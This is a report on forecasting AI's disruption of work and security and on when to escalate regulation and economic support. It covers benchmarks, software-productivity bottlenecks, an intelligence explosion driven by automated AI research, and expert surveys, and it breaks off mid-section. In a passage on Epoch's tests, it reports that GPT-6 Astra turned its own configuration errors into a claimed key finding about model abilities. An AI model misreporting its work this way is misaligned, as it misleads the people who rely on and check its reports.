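# Forecasting how advanced AI will disrupt society, and deciding when stronger policy is warranted

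## What disruption means and what it is to escalate policy

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write, program, analyse data and carry out long stretches of office work with little supervision. Researchers use the term "frontier models" for the most capable systems at a given time. The companies that build them release stronger ones every few months. While the effects of these systems are still hard to see, a government has to decide what to require of the companies and what help to offer people whose work or safety the systems affect.

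The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries, and it deliberately recommends no policy.

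Disruption here means change in work, security or public life that comes faster than people and institutions can adjust to it. If an occupation shrinks by half over thirty years, most of the loss happens through retirement, but if it shrinks that much in three years, people in mid-career lose their livelihoods and the colleges that train newcomers have no time to change their courses. A government can therefore reduce disruption by slowing the change or by helping people adjust faster. Escalating policy means moving from a weaker measure to a stronger one, for example from voluntary disclosure to mandatory testing.

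### Three stages that can come years apart

A claim that AI "will do this job by 2030" is ambiguous. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the US research organisation RAND, separate three stages that such claims tend to run together:

- **Capability.** Some AI system can do the task for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
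- **Deployment.** Firms have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
- **Societal transformation.** The effects start to show up, at scale, in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, while economists usually forecast the last. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

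How long the gaps last is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment and so shorten the gaps. The first stage is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because a laboratory test can establish a narrow skill much more easily than the broad, real-world competence that people worry about.

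The stages can happen at different times, as with the work of junior analysts at investment banks, who build financial models, format presentations and summarise documents. *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline* (Adams, 2026) describes an interview with the chief executive of an investment bank, who said that Anthropic's model Claude and specialised tools such as Rogo can now do most of an analyst's tasks, faster and more accurately. This is one executive's opinion, not a test, but it suggests that much of the capability already exists.

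Banks are partway through deploying AI. Rogo's clients include Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, and Citi introduced Rogo in November 2026, according to Davies in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs*. But *Global Banks Are "Reaching a Consensus"* (Dong Jing, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, quotes a former head of Barclays who expects banks to keep adding AI one use at a time for some years.

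The evidence conflicts at the third stage. The Bloomberg report, which Fortune carried as *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026), describes banks cutting their junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds. Dong attributes the figure to a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, who doubts that banks will stop hiring graduates altogether. Bank of America was expecting 2,000 new full-time staff that month. Five months later, Davies wrote that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry. Both accounts could be true, since "as much as" describes the deepest cut and the industry total could still hold steady. Neither account includes a count of people hired.

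The job may also be changing in ways that a headcount would miss. Adams cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States. The roles most exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed to call for skills that employers traditionally expect of senior staff. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. It belongs to the first stage because a government can learn from a high figure what employers could do, but very little about what they have done.

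The stages matter for policy because different harms begin at different stages. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues think security policy should respond to demonstrated capability. They think labour policy can respond to effects observed in statistics, but only if the government has built its benefit systems years beforehand. They concede that the two kinds of policy overlap in practice.

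### The ladder of rules for developers

Measures aimed at AI companies vary in force, and the weakest are voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Many rely on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model shows a specified capability, but nobody outside the company can enforce the promise.

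Disclosure duties come next. They legally require a company to publish what it knows but let it decide whether to release a model. California and New York already require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes.

Mandatory testing goes further than a disclosure duty, which a company can meet even if it has little to disclose. The *Advanced AI Framework*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, would require the largest developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The requirement would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a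 year on AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's own risk assessment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the testing requirement as a step beyond President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

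A failed test keeps a model off the market only if someone has the power to block its release, and the leading companies differ on whether anyone should. OpenAI's plan does not let the evaluator stop a deployment, while Anthropic's could let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the central difference between the two plans. Anthropic's framework is more tentative than that contrast implies, since it offers blocking as one of several possible approaches, and in one version the agency would have to go to court first.

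The strongest measures limit the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes "speed limits" on the use of AI to build better AI, which would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. A general pause in development would be stronger still, but Amodei rejects it as infeasible and undesirable.

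The examples for three of these five steps come from Anthropic. The rules it proposes would apply to Anthropic and its competitors, so its drafts are best read as one interested party's proposals.

Measures differ not only in force but also in whether they prevent harm, as testing before release does, or respond to it, as incident reporting mostly does. The Institute for Law & AI argues that prevention is most valuable when a harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and can easily cover more than it should. Responding lets a society learn from what went wrong, but only after some people have been harmed. A cyberattack on a power grid and a slow loss of trust in news may therefore call for different measures even if they do equal damage.

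### The ladder of economic support

The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), also from June, sets out a parallel series of measures to help people adjust. It arranges them by severity and would use the unemployment rate as the main guide to which ones apply. The mildest include grants for retraining and wage insurance, in which the government temporarily covers part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. If unemployment reaches recession levels, the framework adds longer unemployment insurance and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits. Beyond that, it envisages lasting income support for a large part of the workforce. It lists universal basic income and new taxes on AI use as options but does not yet endorse them.

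The lower steps are designed on the assumption that a displaced worker will find another job and needs help getting there, while the upper steps allow for the possibility that many people may have no such job to find. As disruption worsens, a government would therefore have to withdraw some measures as it adds others. Anthropic warns that some tools suited to a temporary shock could do damage in a permanent restructuring, because they tie income more tightly to employment when income needs to depend on it less.

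At recession-level disruption, Anthropic would support rules on how fast firms displace workers, as long as the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to competitors. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a four-part framework from the Washington think tank Brookings, likewise begins with "brakes" that buy time.

### Indicators, thresholds and triggers: a flood warning

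Neither ladder specifies when to escalate. The terms for discussing this are easiest to learn with a simpler example, such as a town that floods when its river runs high.

Suppose a gauge upstream of a town records the water level every hour. The level is an indicator, a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they expect it to show that trouble is coming or under way. The town council chooses four metres as its threshold, the value at which it will consider or require a response. A trigger is the rule that links the threshold to a response, such as closing the flood barrier when the water reaches four metres. The trigger can work automatically, or it can alert an official who then decides. The water level is a leading indicator because it rises before any house floods. Insurance claims are a lagging indicator because, although they are better evidence of a flood, they come too late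 to help stop it.

Suppose the high water takes six hours to travel from the gauge to the town, and the crew needs eight hours to close the barrier. The town floods for two hours before the barrier closes. Those two hours are the response lag, the time between the start of a harm and when a policy against it takes effect.

The council could lower its threshold to three and a half metres, which the river passes three hours earlier, and have the barrier closed in time. But this would cause more false alarms, cases where the trigger fires and no flood follows. If, over twenty years, the river passed four metres five times and the town flooded on four of those occasions, the higher threshold gave one false alarm. If the river passed three and a half metres twelve times in the same period, with no additional floods, the lower threshold would have given eight. After five or six false alarms, the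 crew may respond more slowly.

Neither setting would have helped in the summer when a cloudburst over the town flooded the streets while the upstream gauge read normal. That was a miss, meaning a harm that fires no trigger. No threshold on that gauge could have caught it, because the rain fell downstream of the gauge.

Deciding whether to escalate policy also requires attribution, which means establishing that AI caused an observed change. If banks recruit fewer graduates, for example, the cause could be weak demand for their services, which would call for a different remedy.

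The town can compare twenty years of readings with twenty years of floods, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disruption from which to choose a threshold. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" partly for a related reason. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years, but experts argued over what each milestone meant, and no single one changed policy much. The researchers prefer to use indicators to structure regular reassessment, without fixing the response in advance.

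Triggers can work poorly even where long records exist. Since 1970, the United States has had a programme to extend unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of timing policy is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, a society can change course but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling trace the argument to that book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Its best-known sentence, which begins "When change is easy,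 the need for it cannot be foreseen", appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

Control gets harder largely for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions arrange their affairs around a technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it emerge and resist change. A bank that has halved its analyst class and rebuilt its work around AI tools will fight a rule it might have accepted two years earlier. Legislatures are also structurally unable to keep up with technology, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this problem as making the dilemma worse for AI.

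The case for waiting rests on option value, which is what a government gains by postponing a costly or irreversible decision until it knows more. Waiting has this value only while the government can still act later, and according to Collingridge, its ability to do so declines as the technology spreads.

Collingridge's book offers remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, managing how entrenched any one of them becomes, and making decisions that can be corrected. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect most of this advice. Part of the advice is to prefer systems of many small units, which Collingridge thought left a society freer to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. This is awkward to apply to AI, because a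 handful of companies now build frontier models in enormous data centres. The preference for correctable decisions is easier to apply. Anthropic, for instance, wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the company's proposed testing rules cover, and suggests that lawmakers could start with lighter enforcement and revisit that choice as models advance.

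## Why the social effects of AI are hard to predict

Collingridge's dilemma would matter much less if governments could foresee what a technology will do to people. With AI, several steps separate what a model can do from its social effects, and a forecaster has to get all of them right. Someone must turn the model's abilities into work that a manager or customer will accept. Other people in the firm then check the work, approve it and sell the result. If the result becomes cheaper, how much more of it customers buy largely determines whether the firm needs more staff or fewer. Meanwhile, AI may speed up its own development, and companies, voters and governments react both to what AI does and to what they expect it to do.

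### From test scores to usable work

Researchers usually measure a model's abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmark designers often calibrate their tests to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And AI companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark.

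Epoch AI, the research group where all three work, built a different kind of test using tasks its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade each model's output by hand, using the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which are roughly tied for first on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the real tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. Anyone who had seen only the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful to Epoch.

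Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch could not have trusted a model to check its own work.

An October round of the same test, with slightly older models, shows more clearly how the work fails. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake would be easy to miss in a finished report, and catching it would require someone who understood the experiment.

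Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. An employee still has to check the whole output and fix it. But once a model's work is reliably good enough, the employer can stop doing the task by hand. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

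A model's scores and its economic effects may change at different times. Its score on a task could rise from 40% to 80% while people keep doing most of the work, and a smaller improvement after that could shift the work to the model. A forecaster who extrapolates from the small effects of the first improvement would underestimate the effects of the second.

Epoch is one organisation grading its own kind of work, and other employers may accept lower-quality work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range, with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with work that a client paid a professional to do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best AI agent matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5% to about 16%.

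Even a high score on that index would leave much unknown. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it and two similar tests, and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Freelance projects come with a brief, while a large part of many jobs is working out what needs to be done.

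AI's remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which employers can plan around by, for example, checking every citation. It is much harder to plan around a weakness that appears only when the work goes wrong.

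### From faster work to finished products

Even if a model becomes good enough at one step of a job, the firm's output may rise very little, because the other steps take as long as before. The best evidence on this comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

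Developers who adopted all three generations recorded 180% more "commits", or saved bundles of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. Lines of code grew even more than commits, increasing about seventeenfold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the human work needed at later stages of production. Someone has to review AI-written code, decide whether to merge it into the main program and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for less of the other.

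A small calculation shows how tight a limit this implies. Suppose a product needs code, *C*, and human review, *R*, with equal weight on each, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*C*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles the amount of code while review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but under any weights output is capped until the firm finds more reviewers or AI takes over some of the reviewing.

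Better coding tools have so far widened the gap between gains in commits and gains in releases. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so releases gained more than a quarter as much as commits. With all three generations of tools, releases gained a sixth as much.

A release also needs users to have a social effect. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data are not yet sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

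The study has limits that matter for policy. It does not cover software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which may save a great deal of work without appearing in any app store. It can measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Software is also the most advanced use of generative AI, so the percentages may not apply to law, medicine or banking.

A government that treated the 180% as a measure of economic change would expect far too much disruption now. But it would be unprepared for a model that can review code as well as write it if it treated the 30% as a permanent limit.

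### From cheaper output to jobs

Even a perfect forecast of productivity would leave open whether employment rises or falls. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 40%, and competition forces firms to cut the price by 40% too. What happens to jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. In a simple model, the quantity they buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*. At 60% of the old price, they buy 0.6^(−*e*) times as much. Each unit needs only 0.6 times as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

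0.6 × 0.6^(−*e*) = 0.6^(1−*e*).

The last column of the table shows what happens if firms pass on only half of the saving and the price falls by 20%.

| Price elasticity (*e*) | Quantity sold if price falls 40% | Jobs if price falls 40% | Jobs if price falls 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% | −33% |
| 1 | +67% | no change | −25% |
| 2 | +178% | +67% | −6% |

The same technology can eliminate nearly a quarter of the jobs in one occupation and increase jobs in another by two-thirds, depending on how much demand grows as prices fall. Demand for tax returns is probably inelastic, because a household needs only one a year however cheap they become. But a small company that could never afford custom software might commission several programs if the price fell far enough.

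How far prices fall matters as much as demand. Prices would fall by only 20% if labour made up half of the firm's costs, or if weak competition let the firm keep half of the saving as profit. Employment would then grow only if the elasticity of demand were above about 2.3. Forecasters would need to know how competitive each industry is as well as how strongly its customers respond to lower prices.

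Elasticities are also difficult to estimate for large changes. Economists infer them from past prices, and a sudden 40% cut may be far outside the range of past changes. Demand can be elastic at first and become inelastic once most customers have what they want. The marketplace results are weak evidence of such a limit for consumer apps, although many apps are free and their makers compete for people's attention.

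The formula treats a job as one unit of labour, but most jobs combine many tasks. If AI takes over some of these tasks and the employer needs fewer hours of human work for the same output, economists call this displacement. The remaining tasks may become bottlenecks, as code review has. If clients still want an accountant to approve their accounts, cheaper bookkeeping could bring in more clients and make accountants busier and better paid.

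AI may also create new tasks, such as supervising a group of AI agents or investigating their mistakes. These tasks help workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than AI. They are especially hard to forecast because nobody can list them in advance. An exposure figure for accountants covers only their present tasks, so it omits the duties they will acquire over the next ten years. Forecasts based on exposure are therefore likely to be biased towards predicting job losses.

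Even a growing occupation may not be safe, because employment could rise until shortly before AI replaces the people in it. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and AI reduces the labour per unit to a half and then to a quarter, with prices falling in step. By the same formula, employment doubles and then quadruples. But if AI then takes over the last human task, the labour per unit and employment both fall to zero. In practice, prices would fall less than this because firms also pay for things other than labour, but employment could still grow before falling to zero.

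### AI that speeds up its own development

The time people have to adjust to AI depends on how fast it improves, and AI itself may change that pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

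As AI systems get better at research, they add to a company's effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Software improvements matter most in the near term because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to design, manufacture and install. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming that AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as it does today.

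Research also gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. The balance between the two forces depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, a doubling in efficiency also doubles the effective workforce, which leads to *r* further doublings in efficiency, then *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the successive gains are half a doubling, a quarter and an eighth, and the process fades. If *r* is 1.2, they are 1.2 doublings, 1.44 and 1.73, and progress accelerates.

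Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and the true value could be below 1 even if they are only modestly wrong.

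Other obstacles could stop the loop even if *r* is high. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Demirer and colleagues found this problem in software production, where faster coding did little to speed up the stages that still depended on people.

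Controlled evidence is scarce. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The gain was large, but running time is easy to measure, and the participants did not have to decide which problem was worth solving. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains inside AI companies have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

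The main consequence for social policy would be less time to adjust. If AI progress became ten times faster and stayed that fast, models would advance as far during a two-year retraining course as they would in twenty years at the current pace. The skills a displaced worker learned on the course might lose their value before the worker graduated.

Protection against some dangers would also lag further behind. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might speed up about equally. Chan and colleagues also accept that even superhuman AI might not transform the wider economy quickly, since experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI research could accelerate sharply long before it affected ordinary workplaces.

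### How people react, and how forecasts change the outcome

Companies and governments respond to AI before its full effects arrive. A bank may hire fewer graduates because its current AI tools do their work, or because its managers expect next year's tools to do so. If the managers are wrong, the bank may later be short of experienced staff, and AI will have disrupted graduate careers without being able to replace the graduates. Students may avoid an occupation they expect to disappear, creating a shortage of workers in it. Voters may demand rules that slow deployment. The waiting period Amodei proposes between AI generations would change the pace a forecaster had assumed.

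People react to forecasts, and some forecasts help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues observe that models which project AI progress from computing power increasingly shape investment. If a forecast of rapid progress persuades investors to pay for more data centres, the extra computing power makes rapid progress more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival before the technology arrives, because it expects the rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

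Some forecasts lead people to prevent what was predicted. If a good warning prompts a town to close its flood barrier in time, the streets stay dry, and someone who only compared warnings with floods would record a false alarm. Similarly, a forecast of mass unemployment could lead a government to act early enough to avert it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that are conditional on a decision. An official considering a policy needs to know whether it would change the chance of an event, so a single estimate of 20% is not enough. A more useful pair of forecasts would estimate how many displaced workers will still be unemployed after a year if the government funds wage insurance, and how many if it does not. These forecasts remove some of the confusion because they specify the government's response. However, the pair cannot be fully tested, because the government will take only one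 of the two courses.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often disagree sharply about the timing and risks of advanced AI. Much of the argument about AI's social effects is about whether it will spread as earlier technologies did.

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI is a "normal" technology, one that people and institutions will adopt gradually and can keep under control. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's later presentation of the argument, divides the process by which AI affects society into stages much like those of Sarma and colleagues. However, it separates early adoption, as when people make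 simple apps for themselves, from society's later adaptation, as when they come to expect software tailored to each person. Tests of models do not show whether products are useful, and progress at one stage does not remove the limits on the next.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they replied that anyone converted by this disappointment might not have understood the thesis. Their argument is that the later stages are slow, and it would hold even if models kept improving quickly, so an impressive new model does not refute it. They also argue that technical progress is easier to predict than social impact, and give the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts as an example.

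The opposing view is that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can substitute for human thinking in general. A loom replaced one kind of skill, and weavers' children could learn another. If AI can learn the next occupation as easily as the last, displaced workers may have no better work to move to. AI might also do much of the work of adapting firms to use it. Electricity was slow to raise factory productivity partly because engineers and managers had to work out how to use it, whereas a capable AI system could redesign a firm's procedures, connect its old databases and train its staff.

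*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Its author suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people, including the author, want it to be true. Even if this is true, it isn't evidence against their thesis. Chan and colleagues offer a more substantial argument because they specify how AI research could accelerate and what might prevent that.

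The two views are closer than their labels suggest. Both allow for delays from regulation, physical experiments and construction. They disagree about how much of the remaining delay comes from thinking that AI could do, and how much from things that more intelligence would not speed up, such as building trust, assigning legal responsibility or persuading staff who stand to lose from the change.

Current evidence does not settle whether the slow-diffusion view or the general-substitution view of AI is right. The small rise in software releases fits slow diffusion, but someone who expects general substitution would also predict bottlenecks until AI can do the remaining tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the difficulty by describing the two positions as worldviews that can each seem self-evidently true to the people who hold them. More revealing evidence would have to come from cases where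 the two views' predictions differ.

Software releases could provide one such case over the next few generations of models. If AI takes over review and release management, releases should start to catch up with the growth in code. If organisations are the main obstacle, the gap should persist even after models can review code reliably. Use of new programs would need to rise as well, since AI could easily produce many releases that nobody wants.

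It would also be useful to measure how long firms take to put a new capability into routine use. If AI can help with its own deployment, this time should shrink from one generation of AI to the next, including in old firms with complicated systems. The clearest comparisons would come from lightly regulated work, since legal requirements elsewhere, such as a doctor's approval in a hospital, could keep adoption slow however capable the AI had become.

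Researchers could test the claim about general substitution more directly by watching who does new tasks. Suppose companies begin to hire people to supervise AI agents. If people still do that work a decade later, and it employs many of those whom AI displaced, AI will look much more like earlier technologies. If AI takes over the supervision within a year or two, and then whatever work comes next, the comparison with the loom will be wrong. Researchers would need to follow individual workers, because total employment could stay steady while people moved through a series of short-lived occupations.

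If AI research sped up while a company's staff and computing power stayed roughly constant, that would be evidence for the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, but it would not show that hospitals, schools and banks could put the results to use any faster.

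## How forecasts of disruption are made and how they have fared

Governments need estimates before anyone settles the argument between slow diffusion and general substitution. Forecasters produce them by surveying experts, pooling the judgments of panels and markets, extending trends, building economic models and writing scenarios. Most of these forecasts concern capability, the first of the three stages described earlier, and don't cover when people will feel the effects.

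### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. It gave a 50% chance by 2116 of "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires firms to deploy the technology. But for both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, rather than what firms would adopt. A more likely explanation is that respondents pictured something small when they read "task", such as translating a page, and everything a surgeon or a teacher does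 when they read "occupation".

The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and came up with one partly in response to the question. An adviser could accurately quote the same survey to reassure a minister with 2116 or alarm them with 2047. Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

The direction of change in the forecasts is more consistent than the dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. We can't judge from these shifts how well the researchers forecast. They know AI well, but few of them have practice forecasting, and people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

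### Panels and markets

A forecast of AI's effect on jobs combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how the economy will respond. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

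Respondents first gave their overall forecasts for the economy. They then assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and forecast the economy again under each. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human.

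On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Yet their overall forecast was for growth of about 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official projections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists the reasons they gave, including slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants.

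Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% in 2030. AI experts expected 3.7%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists forecast 6% unemployment, below the level that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They were more pessimistic about labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. They expected it to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, and attributed roughly half of the long-run fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss many of them.

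The median forecasts come with wide uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the economists' 80% intervals for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. More accurate forecasts of capability would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

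Nearly all of the economists' figures for the rapid scenario have a precedent in American history, such as the growth of the post-war decades, and it is hard to know how to interpret this restraint. The economists may be right that economies absorb even extraordinary technologies slowly, or they may have chosen familiar numbers because they had no data on a world like the one the scenario describes. The survey closed in February 2026, so their answers don't reflect anything that has happened since.

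Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool forecasts from much larger crowds and update them continuously. They reward accuracy with scores or market winnings, and Metaculus has a good record on short, well-defined questions. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, platforms need to define AGI in a way that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such definitions are usually narrower and easier to meet than what people mean by AGI. The platforms' dates are therefore probably too early for other purposes. Market traders also have little reason to tie up money for a decade, and thin trading makes prices easier to manipulate.

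### Extending a trend

Trend forecasts start from measurements instead of opinions. The most influential series is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *D* days, it reaches a length *H* after

*D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) days.

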